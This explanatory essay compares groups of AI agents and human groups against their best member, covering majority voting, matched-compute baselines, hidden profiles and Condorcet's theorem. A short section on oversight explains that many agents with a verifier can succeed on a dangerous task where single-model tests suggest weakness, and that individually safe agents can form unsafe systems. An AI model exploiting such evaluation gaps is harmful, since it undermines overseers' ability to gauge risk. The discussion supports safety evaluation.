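# When groups of AI agents outperform their best member, and whether they can be overseen

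## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to outperform its best member?

A multi-agent system is a set of AI programs that work together on one task. The programs may vote on an answer, discuss it, split the work or search in parallel. Some of these systems are as small as three chatbots answering the same exam question, while others are much larger. Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, reported that OpenAI put thousands of agents on an open question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

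Developers build groups of AI agents because they expect several agents to do better than one. Whether a group has done better depends on which single agent it is compared with. That could be a typical member of the group, its strongest member, or an agent given as much computing power as the whole group used. The same result can be a success by one comparison and a failure by another.

### Agents, groups and orchestrators

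A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers often count tokens to measure how much computation a model has used. By itself a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop in which the model picks an action, such as a web search or a piece of code to run, reads the result, and picks the next action. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLM stands for large language model), as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

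Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalize the agent loop in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. At step $t$, the agent has a history $h_t$, which starts with the task. The language model implements a decision function $\pi$, which picks the action $\alpha_t = \pi(h_t)$. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the history grows to include both the action and the observation. Two copies of the same model can therefore act as different members of a group, because their histories differ. An agent that rereads and corrects its own work still counts as one agent, since everything happens in a single loop.

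A group is two or more agents that exchange messages, or whose outputs some person or program combines. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. (Official vocabulary differs a little: the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents and "AI agent" for the single unit.)

Kim and colleagues distinguish four ways to arrange a group. In the table, $n$ is the number of agents, $k$ is the number of steps each may take, and $r$, $d$ and $p$ count rounds of orchestration, discussion and side exchange. The numbers of model calls are approximate.

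| Arrangement | Who sends messages to whom | What produces the answer | Model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | Each agent to a merging step, never to each other | The merging step | $nk + 1$ |
| Central orchestrator | The orchestrator to each agent and back | The orchestrator | $rnk + r$ |
| All-to-all | Every agent to every other | Agreement after discussion | $dnk + 1$ |
| Hybrid | As with an orchestrator, plus some exchange between agents | The orchestrator | $rnk + r + p$ |

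Researchers call agents "independent" even when they merge the agents' outputs in different ways. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the merging step pastes the outputs together without comparing them. Other researchers take a majority vote instead, which can give quite different results from the same agents.

In all four arrangements, working in parallel loses some information. A single agent has everything it has seen in one history, whereas the members of a group have to condense what they learn into messages.

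### Ten questions and three agents

Suppose three agents each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and the group's answer is the majority vote.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 7 |
| Agent B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | 5 |
| Agent C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 5 |
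| Majority vote | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| At least one right | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 8 |

The average member scores 17/3, or 5.67, so the vote does better than the average member. Psychologists who study human teams call this weak synergy. It is an easy standard to meet, but a group that meets it does better, on average, than one of the three agents picked at random.

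The best member, A, scores 7, and the vote does worse than that. Beating the best member is called strong synergy, though definitions differ slightly. *Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022) and *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) require the team to do better than its best individual. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) also counts a team that only matches its best member. By this looser definition, a group that ignored B and C and always gave A's answer would have strong synergy, even though it added nothing to A's work. A group "outperforms" its best member only if it does strictly better.

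We also can't know which member to compare the group against until someone has marked the answers, and on a test this short, A's lead over B and C could easily be luck.

At least one agent is right on 8 of the questions. This is the at-least-one-correct bound, the score of a perfect selector that picks a right answer whenever any agent gives one. It is a demanding standard, and it can mislead because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Three agents flipping coins on yes-or-no questions would have a bound of 8.75 out of ten on average, since all three miss a question only one time in eight. A group may also exceed the bound if its agents talk or build on each other's work, because they may reach right answers that none of them had at the start.

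To compare tests with different scales, Pappu and colleagues use the relative synergy gap:

$$\text{relative synergy gap} = \frac{\text{yardstick} - \text{group}}{\text{yardstick}}$$

A gap of zero means that the group matched the yardstick, and a negative gap means that it did better. Against the best member, the vote has a gap of (7 − 6)/7, or about 14%. Against the bound, the gap is (8 − 6)/8, or 25%. Against the average, it is about −6%. Readers need to know which yardstick a quoted gap uses, and this is not always obvious. Pappu and colleagues define the gap against the best member, but they calculate their figures of 6.3% to 41.1% for AI benchmarks against the bound.

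Some psychologists would not call any of this synergy. *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* adopts the view of the researchers Hackman and Larson that synergy is a gain from interaction between members, beyond what a preset formula could extract from their separate efforts. A majority vote is such a formula, so a vote among agents that never interacted cannot produce synergy in this sense, however well it does. If A, B and C had talked and then scored 8, that could be synergy.

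### One agent with the whole budget

Three agents use roughly three times the computation of one, so the comparison with A favors the group. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy (2026)* sets a stricter standard, under which a group has to beat the best single agent while using the same total computation. Researchers call this matched compute.

The ten-question table doesn't show what A would score with triple the budget, so someone has to test it. The simplest way to use the extra budget is to have A answer every question three times and take its most common answer. Language models choose words partly at random, so the runs will differ. Suppose A was unlucky on question 8 and would normally get it right four times in five. Then a vote among three runs of A gets it right about 90% of the time. A could well score 8 this way, and could even get question 9 or 10 right, so its score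 with triple the budget may be higher than the at-least-one-correct bound.

The number of runs that makes the comparison fair is larger than one might guess. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works it out for $K$ agents that discuss for $T$ rounds, where each agent reads the others' latest messages from the second round on. There are $KT$ answers to pay for, plus $(T-1)K(K-1)$ readings of somebody else's message. If $r$ is the share of its own answer in the tokens of a single run (the rest being the question and instructions), the discussion costs as much as

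$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

separate runs. Five agents and three rounds give $15 + 40r$. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment such a discussion used 19,571 tokens, the price of about 22 separate runs. A comparison with a vote of five runs, on the grounds that there were five agents, would have left the single agent with less than a quarter of the group's budget.

People also disagree about what to count when they give a single agent and a group "the same budget", and both of the following choices are defensible. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes a pilot in which a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would then mostly penalize a group for reading the same instructions several times, so that study matches the tokens the agents write. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps instead, but the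 single agent took 7.2 turns on average while the group with an orchestrator took 27.7.

The choice of baseline changes published results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-read nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single run of a single agent and the study also reported a vote among several runs. In 53 of these, the group had no advantage over the vote. The nine studies are not a fair sample, since six were sceptical by design, and many of the lost advantages were small enough to have been noise. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning (2026)* similarly found that single agents did as well as groups or better on questions that require chaining several facts, when both had equal budgets for intermediate reasoning.

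### Where a gain can come from

To outperform A, the group in the example would have to score 8, which means siding with A on the first seven questions and with B on question 8. Neither a majority vote nor any other way of counting votes can do this. On questions 5, 6 and 8, B disagrees with both A and C, but B is right only on question 8. A rule that uses only who agrees with whom cannot distinguish these cases, so it scores at most 7. The group needs something besides the pattern of agreement, and there are three main candidates.

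A majority vote can cancel out individual errors. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the vote is right 78.4% of the time. Voting helps only to the extent that the mistakes are unrelated. All three agents in the example fail on questions 9 and 10, so a vote can't produce the right answer to either. Error correlation, the degree to which members fail on the same problems or give the same wrong answers, tends to matter more than the number of members.

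Agents can divide work by searching different places at once, or each can hold information that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent starts from the same material, no amount of messaging adds information about the answer, because the messages contain only what the agents derived from that material. Discussion may still help a model make better use of what it has, but so may extra thinking by one agent. When the agents hold different information, messages can matter a great deal. Suppose three agents each hold one random digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. Any one or two of the digits give no information about the answer, but all three determine it.

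Real agents don't always manage to pool their information. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of a small open model each saw part of the evidence about four candidates and had to find the best one. After discussion they were right 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The same model given all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens.

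The remaining source of gain is making many attempts and selecting the best. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, a hundred attempts contain at least one success 99.4% of the time. Identifying a success takes a verifier, a procedure that reliably checks whether an answer is right, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs or a set of software tests. A group without a verifier may produce the right answer and fail to identify it, but a group with one can reach the at-least-one-correct bound. One agent that runs a hundred times gets the same benefit as a hundred agents that run once, only more slowly, so the group improves on a single attempt but not necessarily on a single agent with the whole budget.

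### What is left for "emergence"

People often describe groups that beat their members as having "emergent" abilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that the whole exhibits but none of its parts exhibits alone, and distinguishes it from mere accumulation. Its example is a termite colony, which builds a mound that one termite could not. The paper also distinguishes emergent capabilities (the colony can build a mound) from emergent goals (assuming that the colony is trying to build one helps predict its behaviour).

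In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that claims of emergence are usually too informal to dispute, and they propose a test. It divides the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four parts: what both carry, what only the first carries, what only the second carries, and what is available only from the two together. They call the last part synergistic, and they count a system as emergent only if it has some synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. The puzzle of the three digits is a purely synergistic case with three sources instead of two.

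This criterion is an improvement on loose talk, but it is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose two agents are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each agent's answer carries 0.12 bits of information about the truth, and the two together carry 0.22, where one bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Riedl and Rosas, in their worked examples, set the shared part equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, here 0.12, which leaves 0.10 bits of synergy, even though the agents have never exchanged a message. If the agents vote and break ties with a coin toss, they are right 70% of the time, as often as either of them alone. The second agent gives a better idea of when to be confident, because the pair is right 84% of the time when it agrees, but it does not make the vote right more often. Other measures of the shared part would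 leave less synergy, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that theirs is an upper bound.

They report an experiment with actual language models that supports a similar point. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, trying to make the sum match a hidden target, and were told only whether the sum was "too high" or "too low". Groups without special instructions already showed synergy by the proposed tests, but their members were poorly aligned with one another. Across the experiment, neither synergy nor overlap between the agents predicted success on its own, but the combination did.

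When the subject is competence rather than information, a plainer definition of emergence is probably more useful. Under that definition, a group has an emergent competence if it can solve problems that one agent cannot solve with the same information, tools and computation. A group that cancels out its members' errors does not qualify if repeated runs of one agent would cancel them just as well. The three-digit puzzle does not qualify either, despite its synergy, because a single agent that sees all three digits can add them up.

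### Why this matters for oversight

Anyone overseeing a group should care about its gains whether or not they are emergent. Suppose a developer tests a model on a dangerous task, finds that it succeeds on 5% of attempts, and concludes that it is not much use for that task. By the arithmetic above, a hundred agents running that model, with a way to recognise success, would probably manage the task, even though no agent is any better than the test showed.

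Dividing work among agents raises the same problem, even without repetition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of separate narrow systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Together they could design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds can do. It might first arrive as a patchwork of less capable agents that pass each task to whichever agent is best at it, in which case no single model's test results would give warning.

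Like weakness, the safety of individual agents may not carry over to the group. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that each pass their own safety evaluation can still form an unsafe system, and the failures that arise between them often take time to build up, so question-and-answer tests will generally miss them. It recommends assembling the agents as they will be used and watching them over many rounds in a controlled environment, which is harder and more expensive than testing a model once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from companies, governments and universities, lists multi-agent stability as one of its ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and as one of those still being researched.

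## When do human groups beat their best member?

Psychologists have compared groups of people with individuals for about a century. Like a group of AI agents, a group of people has to combine what its members separately know into one answer, and some of that knowledge usually gets lost. Most groups do better than their average member but worse than their best one. On a few kinds of problem, groups beat even the best individuals.

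### Process loss

The psychologist Ivan Steiner summed up the losses in a formula, which he published in 1966 and expanded into a book in 1972:

$$\text{actual productivity} = \text{potential productivity} - \text{process loss}$$

Potential productivity is what a group could achieve if it made the best use of its members' abilities. Process loss comes from poor coordination, as when members duplicate work or talk over the person who has the answer, and from poor motivation, when members try less hard than they would alone. In a chapter on motivation in groups, Stroebe, Diehl and Abakoumkin trace the earliest demonstration of motivation loss to Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. Some of that shortfall is a coordination loss, because people don't all pull at the same moment. Stroebe and his colleagues also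 discuss cases in which people try harder in a group than alone, which Steiner's formula has no term for.

In 1982 Gayle Hill reviewed the experiments that compared groups with individuals. The review measured groups against four standards: one individual, the most competent of several people working separately, those people's pooled answers, and a mathematical model of what they could achieve. Groups generally did better than the average individual, but often worse than the best one and worse than the models predicted. Hill concluded that the evidence supported Steiner's process loss, with some signs of process gain.

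The simplest of these models assumes that a group solves a problem whenever at least one member would have solved it alone. If each of $n$ members independently solves a share $p$ of the problems, the group solves

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

which is the at-least-one-correct bound from the ten-question example, written as a formula. Four people who each solve 30% of the problems would together solve 76%. But suppose that a right answer needs two supporters before the group adopts it. Then the same four people solve only 35%. If it needs three, they solve 8%, far less than any of them would alone. So a great deal depends on how many people have to be right before the group is.

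### Answers that a member can demonstrate

A group can get the right answer even if only one member has it at first, as long as that member can convince the others. In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for this, and called a problem "demonstrable" to the extent that it meets them. The members must agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must know the system well enough to recognize a right answer, and whoever is right must have the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

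A demonstrable answer is a bit like an answer that a verifier can check, except that the other members of the group do the checking. An algebra problem meets the conditions if everyone in the group knows some algebra, but choosing the best candidate for an office does not, because people can reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good.

In 2002, Laughlin, Bonner and Miner found that groups of four solved a highly demonstrable problem in fewer trials than the best of four people working separately. The experimenter randomly assigned the digits 0 to 9 to the letters A to J, and the solvers had to find the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, they proposed an expression in letters, such as A + B, and received the answer in letters. They then guessed what one letter stood for and learned whether they were right.

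In a second experiment, reported in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) varied group size from two to five. Groups of three, four and five all needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals and proposed more complex equations, with no differences among the three sizes. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups, and Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, similarly found that groups of three beat the best individuals on a related puzzle. These results don't show that three is the right group size in general, and according to The Psychologist, Laughlin's team called for tests on other problems.

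Talking could help on this task because the whole group can use a trick that one member finds. For example, the digits 0 to 9 add up to 45 whatever the code is, so a solver who proposes adding all ten letters, A through J, learns at once which letters stand for 4 and 5. Adding the letter for 5 to itself then gives 10, which reveals the letters for 1 and 0. Most people probably wouldn't think of this trick, but anyone who does can explain it in a sentence. Another member may then think of the next trick, and the group can end up with a better method than any member would have found alone.

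These experiments compare each group with different people who worked alone, since nobody can solve the same puzzle fresh both alone and in a group. Random assignment makes the comparison fair on average. The comparison is also a demanding test for groups, because the "best individual" is whoever did best on the day, partly through luck.

Groups do less well when members cannot fully demonstrate that an answer is correct. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991), groups of four tried to work out a hidden rule from examples. The groups proposed correct rules only about as often as the second-best of four individuals, but they matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence had already disproved. This makes sense because one counterexample is enough to show that a rule is wrong, but a member who has the right rule can't prove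 it when other rules may also fit all the examples so far.

It is less clear that successful groups are actually persuaded by explanation. Few studies have watched the members interact, as Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*. A group might also adopt the right answer because the person who has it sounds confident.

### Hidden profiles

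Information can be in the group without ever reaching the decision. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, designed an experiment to test how well groups pool what they know. University students read about three candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A was the best, in the sense that A had the most traits that other students had rated as desirable. In one condition every member read everything. In another, each member read only part of it:

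| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full profile | 8 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad | 1 good, 1 bad |

(The table leaves out neutral facts.) Every member read the same four bad points about A, but each read a different two of the eight good ones. Someone who saw only a quarter of A's good points would naturally prefer B. But if all four members had mentioned everything they knew, the group would have had the full profiles. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

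In a third condition, Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that half of each group would lean towards B and half towards C. They expected the disagreement to bring out more of the hidden facts.

| Condition | Individuals preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 83% |
| Facts split, members lean to B | 25% | 24% |
| Facts split, members lean to B or C | 21% | 12% |

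Discussion helped only the fully informed groups, although the experimenters had warned all participants that others in their group might have different information. Across the two split conditions, 18% of groups chose A, compared with 23% of individuals before discussion, so these groups did worse than their average member. Disagreement between supporters of B and C didn't help either.

Stasser and Titus attribute the failure to which facts members mention. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. This is the same formula as in the previous section, but here it hurts the group because the shared facts favor the wrong candidate. People are also more likely to recall and mention facts that support what they already prefer. After discussion, members of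 the split groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before but no more of the bad points, even though the bad points were mostly what they could have learned from each other.

As a result, groups mostly chose the candidate their members had favored before the discussion. In 47 of the groups, one candidate started with more supporters than any other, and 43 of those groups chose that candidate. Seven split groups chose A, and all of them included at least two members who preferred A from the start. This is close to the rule that a right answer needs two supporters.

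Later experiments suggest that the problem is what people talk about. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how good their decisions were. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list other causes from the literature, including that people can't remember everything they have read.

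Demonstrability also matters when information is split among a group's members. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, gave groups a murder mystery and told some that they had enough evidence to identify the culprit and others that they did not. When the critical clues were split among the members, the groups that believed the case was solvable picked the right suspect more often. Both kinds of group had the same clues, so the belief must have changed how they used them.

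### Finding the expert

A group could avoid much of this by identifying its best member and following that person. Yetton and Bottger studied this strategy in the early 1980s with problems that call for many separate judgments. Their groups did better than the average individual and about as well as their best member. In 2002 Bonner, Baumann and Dalal found that groups playing a code-breaking game gave more weight to their best player when they knew who it was.

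Deferring to the expert works only as well as the group can identify the expert. In the ten-question example, A scored 7 and the other two scored 5. A group that followed A with probability $q$, and otherwise followed one of the others, would score $5 + 2q$ on average. It would have to identify A half the time to equal the majority vote, which scored 6. Even if it always identified A, it would score 7.

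To outperform its best member, a group has to know who is likely to be right about *each question*. Members have some idea who that is when their areas of expertise are obvious, as with a lawyer and an engineer. When their backgrounds are similar, they have to rely on cues such as confidence, and confident people are often wrong.

### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

The studies so far cover one kind of task at a time. A separate line of research is about whether some groups are better than others at nearly everything. Janssens and colleagues contrast it with the work on synergy.

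People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use this pattern to define general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked on five tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlated scores with a few underlying quantities, produced one factor that accounted for 43% of the variation, while the next accounted for 18%. Woolley and colleagues called the first factor collective intelligence, or $c$. A group's $c$ correlated at 0.52 with how well it then played checkers against a computer. A second study, of 152 groups,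 gave similar factors.

The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Over both studies, $c$ had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the highest-scoring member. It correlated more strongly with their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and it was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41, in a subset of the groups).

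Critics have disputed both halves of this result. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that Bates and Gupta ran three studies with 106 groups and concluded that members' average IQ accounts for around 80% of the differences between groups. That would mean a correlation of about 0.9 instead of 0.15.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed six published samples and found that the factor $c$ explains little of the variation on many of the tasks. In the first study from the 2010 data, for example, $c$ correlated at 0.86 with the visual puzzles but only 0.38 with brainstorming, so it accounts for about 14% of the differences in brainstorming. They also suspected that lack of effort had inflated the correlations, since a group that barely tries will do badly on everything. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective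 Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misread some of the evidence and that the data do not support the point about effort.

In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues, again including Woolley, then combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The factor accounted for 44% of the variation, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.27. How members worked together predicted $c$ best, followed by individual skill and then group composition. This is much more data than any critic has collected, but all 22 studies came from the same research team and used its own set of tests, and only about half had been published.

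Whether a study reproduces the collective intelligence factor, $c$, has depended a lot on who did it. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. Most of the independent samples were small, so they could easily have missed a real effect. The review also found a correlation of 0.26 between $c$ and performance on other group tasks, about half the figure first reported in 2010. Earlier meta-analyses had found an average correlation of 0.28 between group performance and the members' average IQ, but in the five samples that measured both $c$ and IQ, IQ predicted almost nothing (0.06).

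Even supporters of a single factor have moved away from it. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley reanalyzed the same 22 studies in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025) and now prefer a hierarchical model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

IQ-style tests of groups probably measure something, but it isn't clear how much of it is just effort and individual ability. The dispute matters less here because the factor, $c$, ranks groups against other groups. A group could have a high $c$ and still do worse on every task than its best member would have done alone.

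### Diversity and ability

Some theorists have tried to prove that groups can beat their best members, given the right mix of people. The best-known result comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions with different values. Each solver starts from some solution, improves it as far as he or she can, and gets stuck. The members of a team work as a relay, each starting from where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the solution any further. (Condorcet's jury theorem, by contrast, concerns people who vote without building on one another's work.)

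The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Solvers never make a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Whatever the solution, unless it is already the best, some solver in the population can improve it.
- One type of solver has the highest average score, with no ties.
- The pool of candidates is large, every type turns up in it, and the teams are big enough.

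Then a team picked at random from the pool will outperform a team of its best individual performers.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two types of solver.

| Starting value | P alone | Q alone | P and Q in relay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.25 | 2.75 | 4 |

Type P performs better alone than type Q. In a pool of 500 Ps and 500 Qs, the ten best performers are all Ps, and together they score 3.25, the same as one P. Ten people picked at random will include both types about 499 times in 500, and then they score 4, which beats both the team of top performers and their own best member.

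The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called the argument fundamentally flawed and a misuse of mathematics. Her main complaint is that the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. In a large enough pool, the "best performers" are copies of one solver, and copies add nothing to each other. The theorem therefore compares a group with some variety to a group of identical solvers. It does not show that a diverse team beats a team of able people who differ from one another, and the sensible team to pick from the example is one P and one Q.

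Hong and Page also ran computer simulations in which the best performers were not exact copies, and the random teams still won. Thompson attributed this to randomness, not diversity. Daniel Singer defended the diversity interpretation in 2019, and Page, in *Making the Difference*, argues that the gain is real because tools can achieve more in combination than separately. But the simulations gave each solution a random value, unrelated to the values of its neighbors. On smoother problems, where similar solutions have similar values, teams of the best performers tend to do better. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that we can't reliably determine when from these models.

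Thompson seems to be right about the theorem. The relay still helps explain how a group can get past the point where its best member is stuck, but it assumes that everyone can tell which of two solutions is better. That was true of the people solving letters-to-numbers problems but not of those choosing a student president.

### What a group needs

Human evidence suggests that a group can match its best member if it knows who that is, and beat that member if it knows who is good at what. Demonstrable answers help more, because the group then needs only one member to be right, no matter which one, and can approach the at-least-one-correct bound.

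Of the three, only pooling information can take a group beyond that bound, to answers that none of its members would have given alone. It is also the one people are worst at. Four students who all prefer B can discover that A is better only if each shares facts that the others haven't heard and that count against B.

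## When does a vote among AI models beat the best model?

The simplest way to combine several AI models is to ask them all the same question and take the most common answer. The models exchange no messages, so one model can't talk another out of a right answer or explain a right answer to it. A vote can therefore beat its best member only through mistakes that cancel out. This works when the members are about equally good and tend to fail on different questions. Today's models tend to fail on the same questions, and where researchers have measured a gain over the best model, it is usually a few percentage points at most.

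### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that $n$ voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. If $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ that makes a majority. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ grows with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. With $p = 0.7$, the majority is right 92% of the time with 11 voters and more than 99.99% of the time with 101. If $p$ is below one half, the majority in a large group is almost certainly wrong.

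*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: there are only two options and an odd number of voters, who are independent, equally reliable and better than chance. The two-option assumption matters least, because with more options the right answer can win without a majority if the wrong votes are split among the others.

A user who has the votes in hand can say more than $P_n$ does. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that wins by $d$ votes is right with probability

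$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

Given the margin, the probability that the majority is right doesn't depend on the number of voters. Fourteen advisers with $p = 0.7$ are right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. Two such advisers who agree are also right 84.5% of the time, because their margin is also two votes.

In 1996 the political scientist Nicholas Miller illustrated Condorcet's jury theorem with university students' answers to multiple-choice tests. He treated each question as an election and scored an imaginary "plurality student" who always gives the most popular answer. This student generally did better than the average real student. That is weak synergy, and the theorem guarantees nothing stronger because it assumes that all voters are equally good, which leaves no best voter for the majority to beat.

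### Unequal voters

Suppose three independent voters have accuracies of 70%, 70% and 80%. All three are right 39.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 43.4% of the time, so the majority is right 82.6% of the time, more often than the best voter. If their accuracies are 60%, 60% and 90%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, and the group would do better to let the best voter decide.

With three voters, the majority differs from the best voter only when the other two agree against it. The vote is therefore more accurate only if the agreement of those two is stronger evidence than the best voter's opinion. A voter with accuracy $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$ of being right, and when two independent voters agree, their odds multiply. Two voters at 0.7 have combined odds of $7/3 \times 7/3$, or about 5.4, which is more than the odds of 4 for a voter at 0.8. Two voters at 0.6 have combined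 odds of 2.25, far below the odds of 9 for a voter at 0.9.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and gives each voter a weight:

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

If voters are independent and the two answers are equally likely, the best possible rule is to add up the weights behind each answer and choose the one with the larger total. In the first group, any two voters outweigh the third, so the best rule is an ordinary majority. In the second group, the two weaker voters have a combined weight of 0.81 against the best member's 2.20, so the best member should decide alone. It would take six voters with an accuracy of 0.6 to overrule one with an accuracy of 0.9.

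With these weights, a vote among independent voters never does worse than its best member, because following that member is one of the options. But setting the weights requires knowing each model's accuracy, which means testing the models on questions with known answers. Asking the models how sure they are is a poor substitute. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) weighted votes by the certainty that the models stated. One small Llama model often gave a certainty of zero on answers that were better than guesses, and on one of the two collections of arguments the weighted vote did worse than the simpler voting rules.

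### What correlated voters are worth

Independence is the assumption that matters most. Its effect is easiest to see when a group averages numerical estimates instead of counting votes. Suppose $n$ estimates each have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

An average of $m$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

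$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it. Three estimates with $r = 0.77$ are worth 1.18 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 1.3. Even weak correlation matters in a large group. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand members with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones.

The formula is only a rough guide for votes, since two groups with the same correlation can perform differently. Suppose that in one group every voter is right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 55% of the time on the other half. In another group, every voter is right 77.5% of the time on 80% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, which are trick questions. Both groups have an average accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.11 between voters, so by the formula neither can be worth more than about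 nine independent voters. But a very large vote would get every question right in the first group and only 80% right in the second, because it would get every trick question wrong.

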